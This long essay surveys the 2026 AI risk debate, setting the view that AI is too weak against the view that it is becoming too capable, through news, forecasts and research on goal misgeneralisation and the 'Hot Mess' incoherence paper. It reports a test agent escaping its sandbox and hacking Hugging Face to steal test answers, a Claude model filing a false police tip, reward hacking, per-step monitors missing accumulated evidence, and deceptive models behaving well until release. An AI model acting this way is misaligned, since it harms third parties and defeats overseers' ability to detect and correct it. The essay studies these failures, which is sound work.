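In April 2026, nine months after an agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable to sell to the public. The company gave access only to a small number of trusted cybersecurity firms, because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems that a general release could have caused widespread disruption. Olle Häggström's August 2026 essay *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* uses Mythos as its example of a system whose danger plainly comes from its competence.

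Anyone who suspected a publicity stunt could point to GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019 over fears of fake news and later released. But a claim about hacking is easier to check than one about fake news, because a program's owner can confirm whether a flaw in it is real. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software during 2026. The American government also took the danger seriously, and imposed a measure that no company would choose as advertising. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

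Mythos fits the competence view less well than Häggström suggests, because the immediate worry was misuse by criminals or hostile governments.

Anthropic came closer to the competence view on 5 June, when it published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement. It warned that AI might begin to drive its own development within a few years, and argued that the world should have the option to slow down or pause. OpenAI made a similar statement three days later. Headlines around the world said the companies wanted a pause as soon as possible, though neither had asked for that. The Swedish columnist Björn Jeffrey dismissed the report as "today's cry wolf" because Anthropic had issued such warnings several times in three years. Häggström replied that three years is not a long time to warn people about something so important.

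### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but the company did not know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI said the attacker was one of its own test agents, according to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was running it on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The agent escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. It found no evidence of changes to its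 public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected its partners' or customers' data.

Headline writers said the agent had gone "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports several specialists' views on whether that was the right word. Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought it wasn't. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, and it did so by cheating. He added that the agent had not invented a new kind of hacking. It stood out because it combined several weaknesses and kept going into a live system.

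Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended. He did not think the agent had developed malicious goals. But he said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, so it is misleading to say the agent only did what it was told.

Woodward and Hobbhahn agree about most of what happened, but disagree about whether an instruction includes the limits that everyone takes for granted. A student who is told to get full marks and burgles the examiner's office for the answers has followed the instruction in Woodward's sense, but few teachers would call him obedient. Copied answers also wouldn't have shown how well the agent could exploit the flaws in the test, which is what OpenAI wanted to measure, although the break-in itself was impressive evidence of hacking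 ability.

If the agent was trying to do what OpenAI wanted and misunderstood, a more capable agent would have stayed inside the test environment. If it was only pursuing a high score, a more capable one would have escaped sooner and been harder to catch. The second explanation seems more likely, because a closed environment is a fairly clear sign that the agent was meant to stay in it.

 This remains a guess, since OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to reconstruct how the failure occurred. (Researchers have designed laboratory experiments to tell such explanations apart.)

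The incident resembles Steve Omohundro's 2008 example of a chess robot, which he expected to seek resources because they would help it win. The agent had an equally harmless goal, a high test score, and broke into a company to achieve it. But nobody has reported that the agent tried to preserve itself, and OpenAI had deliberately loosened the safeguards that might have stopped it.

After the break-in, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that evaluates an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that it hadn't already done this. If a certain kind of action is twice as likely during a break-in as during ordinary work, one such action is hardly a reason to stop the agent, but ten independent ones multiply the odds of a break-in by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A monitor that looks at one step at a time will miss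 this accumulated evidence, and the agent at Hugging Face took many thousands of steps.

Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that researchers had run tests like this for years, but he thought the models were now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. He still thought OpenAI should have isolated the test environment.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was much harsher. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he pointed out that millions of software developers use similar agents every day with few problems. OpenAI, he wrote, had added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into a poorly secured environment. He compared this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He thought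 OpenAI took such risks mainly because its staff believed they were racing towards superintelligence, though he cited only unnamed sources for this.

OpenAI's negligence gave the agent the chance to break into Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why the agent took that chance. Uber was also negligent in Tempe, but its software failed at its task, whereas OpenAI's agent succeeded at something nobody wanted. Better containment and monitoring would help in both cases, but a more capable agent needs stronger containment. Newport's reading is therefore compatible with the competence view, although he rejects most of its supporters' predictions and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

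### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's had but were locked in a race to get there first.

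Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He cited models from several developers that had hacked their way out of tests and into real companies without anyone asking them to.

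Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball found this odd, noting that a junior researcher had repeated what Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had said years earlier. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) probably gives the best explanation, which is that the break-in at Hugging Face seven weeks before had given people a concrete example. It also mentions growing worry about jobs and data centres.

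Politicians responded quickly. Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued loudly for beating China at AI, called the risks frightening and said guardrails were needed. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". At the end of the month, AI pioneers and executives warned that the chance to act might pass once AI began improving itself, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

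Forlini complained, fairly, that Coxon offered no documents, no specific cases of negligence and no proposed law. Coxon's post was good evidence of what people at the companies believed, but much weaker evidence that they were right. Gary Marcus drew nearly the same distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He rejected the idea that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 and said that constant attention to extinction had made AI's existing harms worse. But he valued Coxon's account of opinion inside the labs and defended him against people spreading lies about his career.

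### Warnings before a share sale

Critics again called such warnings marketing, and much more money was now at stake. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own sale. O'Connell (2026) argued in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry attract investment. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) accused executives of drawing attention away from data centres and military AI while they got rich. Other critics said the companies wanted regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

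Coxon is a poor example of someone talking up a share price. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product was also an odd way to attract investors just before a sale. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, and wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that these people had sounded increasingly frightened.

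The insiders therefore probably mean what they say. This doesn't refute O'Connell's charge, because even a sincere warning that a product might overpower humanity can attract investors, who may infer that the product is powerful.

Häggström thinks nobody needs to settle the companies' motives, because many independent researchers, including Nobel laureates, share the concern. He is right that a claim can be true even if it profits the person who makes it. The insiders also see new models weeks before the public does, so their reports about what AI can do deserve attention. This early access lends less support to their estimates of the risk of extinction, because they cannot learn from an unreleased model how a superintelligence would behave. People who already fear superintelligence may also be more likely to join a company like Anthropic, which would make agreement among its staff less informative.

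### Häggström's two camps

Häggström divides people who worry about AI into those who think it isn't intelligent enough and those who, like him, think it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. He accuses the first group of giving no good reason to expect AI's limits to last. He writes that they usually offer no argument, and otherwise say that AI is only a collection of simple mathematical operations. He answers that a brain is only a collection of particles bumping into one another, and brains are intelligent.

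That refutes the argument about simple operations, but Häggström doesn't name anyone who makes it, or anyone who played down the abilities of Mythos. His charge is also untrue of the first camp's history. Alan Bundy argued that intelligence has many dimensions, Melanie Mitchell argued that it can't be separated from human values, and Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning with experiments to support them. All three gave reasons for their views, although much of what they predicted no longer holds.

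The charge fits the autumn of 2026 better. Newport came closest to arguing for a lasting limit. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that larger language models won't be nearly enough, and that many technical innovations are still missing. His best point is that recursive self-improvement doesn't explain how today's models will lead to superintelligence, since the labs say only that the models will work it out.

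The lack of an explanation is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the process will fail. Newport doesn't say which innovations are missing or why AI couldn't help find them. He also stresses that many impressive AI systems, such as those that drive cars and study proteins, have little to do with language models. If so, AI could keep advancing even if language models reached a limit.

Ball wrote that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed, not the probabilities. He thinks the industry has set the terms by exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball is right that interviewers should ask where such a number comes from, since nobody has a reliable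 way to calculate it. But the industry did not invent the story, which I. J. Good told in 1965 and Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

Jerry Kaplan, who had called runaway machines a design failure in 2017, was blunter. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems would come alive, realise that people were exploiting them and wipe out humanity. Few serious people had predicted that; Hawking, for example, had said on Reddit in 2015 that the risk was competence, not malice. More usefully, Kaplan compared a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and said that agents are different. His main worries included cybersecurity and product liability. On this view, danger depends heavily on what people allow a system to do, which fits neither of Häggström's camps.

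A group of British politicians and a bishop asked the Prime Minister to ban the creation of superintelligence. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) objected that the word has no usable meaning, and that the proposed bill also covered anything that might reasonably assist such a system's development. He thought this could include the chips in a phone, or a container of rare books on its way to be used for training. That is a serious defect in a bill with sentences of up to life in prison, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real. Robbins also regarded the apocalypse as a worry of the elite, a claim that polls can test.

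Of these critics, only Newport relied much on a claim that the technology would remain limited, and he mostly asserted it without arguing for it. The others argued about who has power over the debate, what a law should cover and what agents should be allowed to access. Häggström had come to doubt that the two camps could work together. Newport's conclusion suggests that this may be too pessimistic, because he also wants governments to intervene against the leading labs, even though he thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale.

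### The Riemann hypothesis and METR's time horizons

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in a form that a computer can check step by step, and independent checks confirmed it the next day. Williams wrote that it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. In September, AI had solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward.

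Mathematics suits AI training better than most work does, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well if a computer can score millions of attempts, but badly if nobody will know for a year whether an attempt succeeded, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

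On the same day as the proof, METR published new measurements of what it calls a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of four hours therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself works or how long it can safely be left alone.

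Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The best models had reached about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had since reached up to 27 hours. Another year at the same pace would bring that to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

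Models did much worse at some tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", was not surprised. These results make a better case for a lasting limit than any of the autumn's sceptics did, because there is a reason why progress on such tasks might be slower. But the limit may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

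An earlier METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had more influence on forecasts. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This would be an early form of the feedback that I. J. Good described. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

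### People who changed their forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast date at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than he had thought and partly because a new Claude model impressed him. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates.

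METR then published a report on Anthropic, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the total speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, one way to get this figure is 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7.) Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their definition, which is more usable than the one Robbins complained about, is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI.

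The forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3⁰·⁸, or about 1.2 times, a much smaller figure.

Other forecasters also came to expect faster progress. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that forecasts she had made on 14 January already seemed much too conservative a month later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He found that people with the best records at predicting world events had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too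 optimistic. He counted himself among those who had been too cautious.

Paul Christiano, who had defined alignment in 2018 and later worked on AI safety for the American government, said that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. But he had been working on the problem for years. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Todd had also taken advanced AI seriously well before 2026. Measurements and experience with new models changed their minds about when it would arrive. None of them had previously thought AI was dangerous mainly because it was stupid. METR's report also led many people to forecast earlier dates, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

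### Right direction, doubtful speed

Dan Williams takes a position between the camps. He separates three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He thinks the people who make these claims are probably right about the direction of each change, but doubts that the changes will be as fast or as large as they expect.

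One of his reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence. This argument gets weaker as supporting evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives the fast version a 2 per cent chance, then sees results that are ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Their estimate should rise to about 17 per cent, which is still low but too high to ignore. The forecasting record should also worry sceptics. In a 2022 tournament, expert forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

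Williams accepts that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive. He lists Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so he too leaves room for concern without predicting extinction. If Williams is right, people have more time to prepare for capable machines than Häggström thinks, but they still have to prepare. METR's results fit Williams's position fairly well, since they show very fast progress on some tasks and much less ability on others.

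### Failures in the same year

Most people saw little of this progress. The day after Coxon's warning spread, *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described AI as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory. A typical manager used it to write emails and as a better search engine, and couldn't understand the hype, while a researcher at Anthropic watched unreleased models improve all day and discussed the end of the world in the evening. Both described their own experience accurately, and each had good reason to find the other's account strange.

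There was plenty of new evidence for the incompetence view. Before the American elections in November, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. For Claude the figure was one in three. The report came out in the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

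On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Fortune also reported that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. A car can be safer than a person on an ordinary road and still do something at a roadblock that no sensible driver would do. The teacher who questioned Hawking in 2015 had called this "edge case unpredictability".

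The third failure looks more like the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, during Anthropic's own testing or internal use, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police later called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Saxe had attributed the Hugging Face incident to the models' growing power, but Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. Even a fairly weak model could affect the real world by accident once it had a live connection. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

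## Experiments that separate blunders from the pursuit of a wrong goal

After an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders can only guess whether the agent misunderstood its task or pursued the wrong goal, because nobody can rerun the event with one detail changed. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, and some of the earliest examples came from video games.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by OpenAI in December 2016, describes a program that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for finishing it. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other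 boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for hitting targets had changed which strategy was best. Suppose a boat that completes the course collects 1,000 points in two minutes, while a boat in the lagoon collects 100 every ten seconds. The second boat has 1,200 points after two minutes, so a program that maximises points should stay in the lagoon. A more skilful program would circle faster. The scoring rule was at fault, as was the instruction that emptied the trading account.

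### The coin at the end of the level

A program can also learn the wrong goal from a correct scoring rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

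The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which in training had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when a system in new surroundings keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

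The agent was pursuing the wrong goal, and a more skilled agent with the same goal would have reached the wrong place more reliably. An agent that lacked the skill for the new levels would have died or got stuck, which Langosco and colleagues counted separately as a failure of capability. They argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results, whereas the only risks from a failure of capability are "accidents due to incompetence". These two kinds of failure correspond to the two sides of the public argument about AI.

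The agent might have been aiming for the wall itself, so the researchers ran another experiment that let the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

They also tried to define the difference mathematically. Their method compares how likely a program's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely the path would be if it had none. In a small grid world, this gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a program heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7 per cent for a program that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so nobody can simply apply it to a modern agent.

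Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and his co-authors repeated the experiment and found that an agent could learn to fetch coins anywhere in the level if the training coins were spread over the rightmost fifth. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers got an agent to go for the coin by letting it keep learning in the new levels, without telling it what earned a reward there.

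More varied training data is also the standard remedy for a brittle system, so someone who holds the incompetence view could reasonably count this case as incompetence too. The agent made a similar mistake to the program in Yudkowsky's story, which learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks. But the remedy requires somebody to notice that the coin is always on the right. That is easy in a game, while there may be thousands of such coincidences in the training of a general-purpose model.

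### The "hot mess" essay

These experiments showed that a machine can competently pursue the wrong goal, but not how often capable machines do so. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, suspected such failures would be rare. He thought the fear of a misaligned superintelligence relied on an unstated assumption that a very intelligent machine would also be very coherent, and so would single-mindedly pursue a fixed goal. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, he wrote, yet they are a "hot mess" of changing objectives and self-defeating behaviour.

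Sohl-Dickstein tested this idea with an informal survey of 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five ranked the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour. One person did two of these jobs, but nobody ranked both qualities. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants what he expected to find.

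Within each category, the more intelligent the first group considered an entry, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The scientists also judged machine-learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, which suggests that they understood "coherence" in different ways.

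Sohl-Dickstein admitted that the survey measured opinions. He wrote that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less so because people understand fewer of its actions. He also noted that a system could become more effective even as it became less coherent. He suggested treating effectiveness as roughly a system's total ability multiplied by the share of it that the system applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80 to 30 per cent, effectiveness still rises from 8 to 30.

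That possibility is a serious problem for his conclusion that people should worry less about extinction. A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on LessWrong called the argument "obviously wrong", replying that it works only if a powerful agent must be more coherent than a weaker one to harm it. Humans have wiped out many species that the survey's respondents would presumably have ranked as more coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposed asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

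### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later moved to Anthropic, where he and four colleagues replaced the opinions with measurements. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical method to separate errors that recur from errors that vary.

A system attempts the same question many times. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one. Its variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Each answer therefore misses by the bias plus a deviation of its own. When one squares these misses and averages them, the terms that multiply the two together cancel out, because the deviations average zero. This leaves:

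expected squared error = bias² + variance

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure runs from 0, when a system makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average. As an example, three systems answer a question whose right answer is 100.

| Answers | Bias | Variance | Expected squared error | Incoherence |
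|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 105 | 5 | 0 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 0 |
| 99 or 107, equally often | 3 | 16 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 0.64 |
| 95 or 105, equally often | 0 | 25 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 1 |

The three would score equally badly on an ordinary accuracy test. But the first resembles a machine with a wrong goal because it misses in the same direction every time, while the third resembles a machine that blunders.

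The measure describes the make-up of the errors, not their size, which can produce odd results. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues treat an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and add up the squared differences from the correct list. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and always picks either the right answer or one particular wrong one. Its incoherence on that question then equals the share of its attempts that are right. If the model improves from one right answer in ten to nine in ten, its expected error falls from 1.8 to 0.2, but its incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

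### What the paper found

The research took place in the summer of 2025, and the main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA test and more general ones from MMLU, fixed faults in real software for the SWE-Bench test, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would want to avoid being switched off. The researchers collected 30 answers to each multiple-choice knowledge question, three for each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt.

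The clearest result was that, in every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were markedly more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

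The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. On the easier questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest group, larger models' errors were more incoherent, because bias fell with size about as fast as it did on the easier ones but variance fell much more slowly.

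The researchers also trained small models to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by imitating a simple program that always moves downhill. Larger models did better overall, and bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. They concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. By the same rule, averaging four attempts by the second system in the table would cut its variance from 16 to 4 and its incoherence from 0.64 to about 0.31. Averaging is harder outside a test, because an agent may not be able to undo an action, such as deleting a database, and try again.

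In a post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

That is the incompetence view applied to very capable machines, but it covers only part of the competence view. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, since a science question has a right answer. In the boat race, the second gap was the whole problem. More practice would have made that program circle more consistently, so its incoherence would have fallen as it improved.

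The paper therefore calls for more research on goal misspecification and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Reward hacking still happens. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a range of open models trained by reinforcement learning consistently learned to cheat. In some tests the cheating also led to much worse behaviour of other kinds, but not consistently.

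### Do wrong answers reveal goals?

On 4 February, the LessWrong writer RobertM (2026) published a harsh reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that the technical meaning of "incoherence" had little to do with the ordinary one, and that the paper's conclusions about superintelligence depended on confusing the two.

RobertM pointed out that a system can be biased because it lacks ability, not because it has a different goal. A student who thinks whales are fish will give the same wrong answer in every exam, but not because she is pursuing a goal. This applies to most of the paper's tasks, including the bowl, where the smaller models missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path to it. So a low incoherence score doesn't show that a system has a wrong goal. The CoinRun experiments are a better test for one, because the researchers moved the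 coin, made the wall permeable and watched where the agent went.

High incoherence doesn't rule out a wrong goal either. One commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is to act unpredictably, and a measure of variation could class such play as noise. A burglar who robs a different house every night looks inconsistent if one records the addresses instead of what was stolen. An agent that hacks its way to the answers of a test could likewise take a different route each time.

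RobertM also complained that the paper left out machines that deceive their makers. One of its authors replied, in the discussion below the post, that a deceptive machine would consistently achieve an outcome people did not want, which would show up as bias. But that is true only if the machine pursues the outcome during the measurement. If it behaved well until after its release, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the measurement would detect only its unintended errors.

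The paper also argued that, among all possible systems, those that pursue a fixed goal are extremely rare. RobertM quoted Claude's reply that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. The author agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work to produce every such property. AI companies are working hard to build agents that can complete long projects, so the rarity of such systems is little reassurance.

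### Would varied errors make a capable agent safer?

RobertM asked readers to imagine a system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias. It would almost never make an error, but nearly all of its error would come from variance, so it would be highly incoherent by the paper's definition. He saw no reason to find that incoherence reassuring.

The author thought this would be a much better situation. If such a system pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would differ between copies and change over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to accumulate.

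David Johnston, another commenter, gave a fuller version of this argument. A system that is very good at reaching goals but has the wrong one should fail in the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did. A system that picked a new wrong goal at random for each attempt would probably also forget what it was trying to do halfway through a long project, and then it would flail. Johnston therefore thinks varied errors are some evidence against the scenario that people like Yudkowsky fear, though he called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

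The paper did not test the important step in that argument. It compared separate attempts and, as one author acknowledged, did not study whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. Twenty attempts that go wrong in twenty ways could each be a determined pursuit of a different goal. If one of them broke into a company's network, the harm to the company would be the same whatever happened in the other nineteen.

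A commenter argued that a young civilisation of orcas would much rather have a nematode worm than a human as a neighbour, even if the worm is more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's critics had made a similar point in 2023.

### What the data could support

RobertM thought the abstract overstated the results on model size. He noted that for Gemma 3, another family of models in the paper, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. The author replied that two of the three kinds of evidence showed smarter systems making less coherent errors. One of the two was the 2023 survey itself, which is weak evidence that the measurements confirm the survey. But the author apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it. The post now calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, and the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

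The finding about length has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, whereas a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers no matter who or what did the reasoning.

A further reply, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes a way to find the cause of a failure. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and do the wrong thing anyway. Researchers could repeat the forgotten information just before the decision, or give the agent a chance to ask for what it doesn't know. Failures that remained after both changes would be the most likely to come from wrong values.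 The writer expects few to remain but reports no results.

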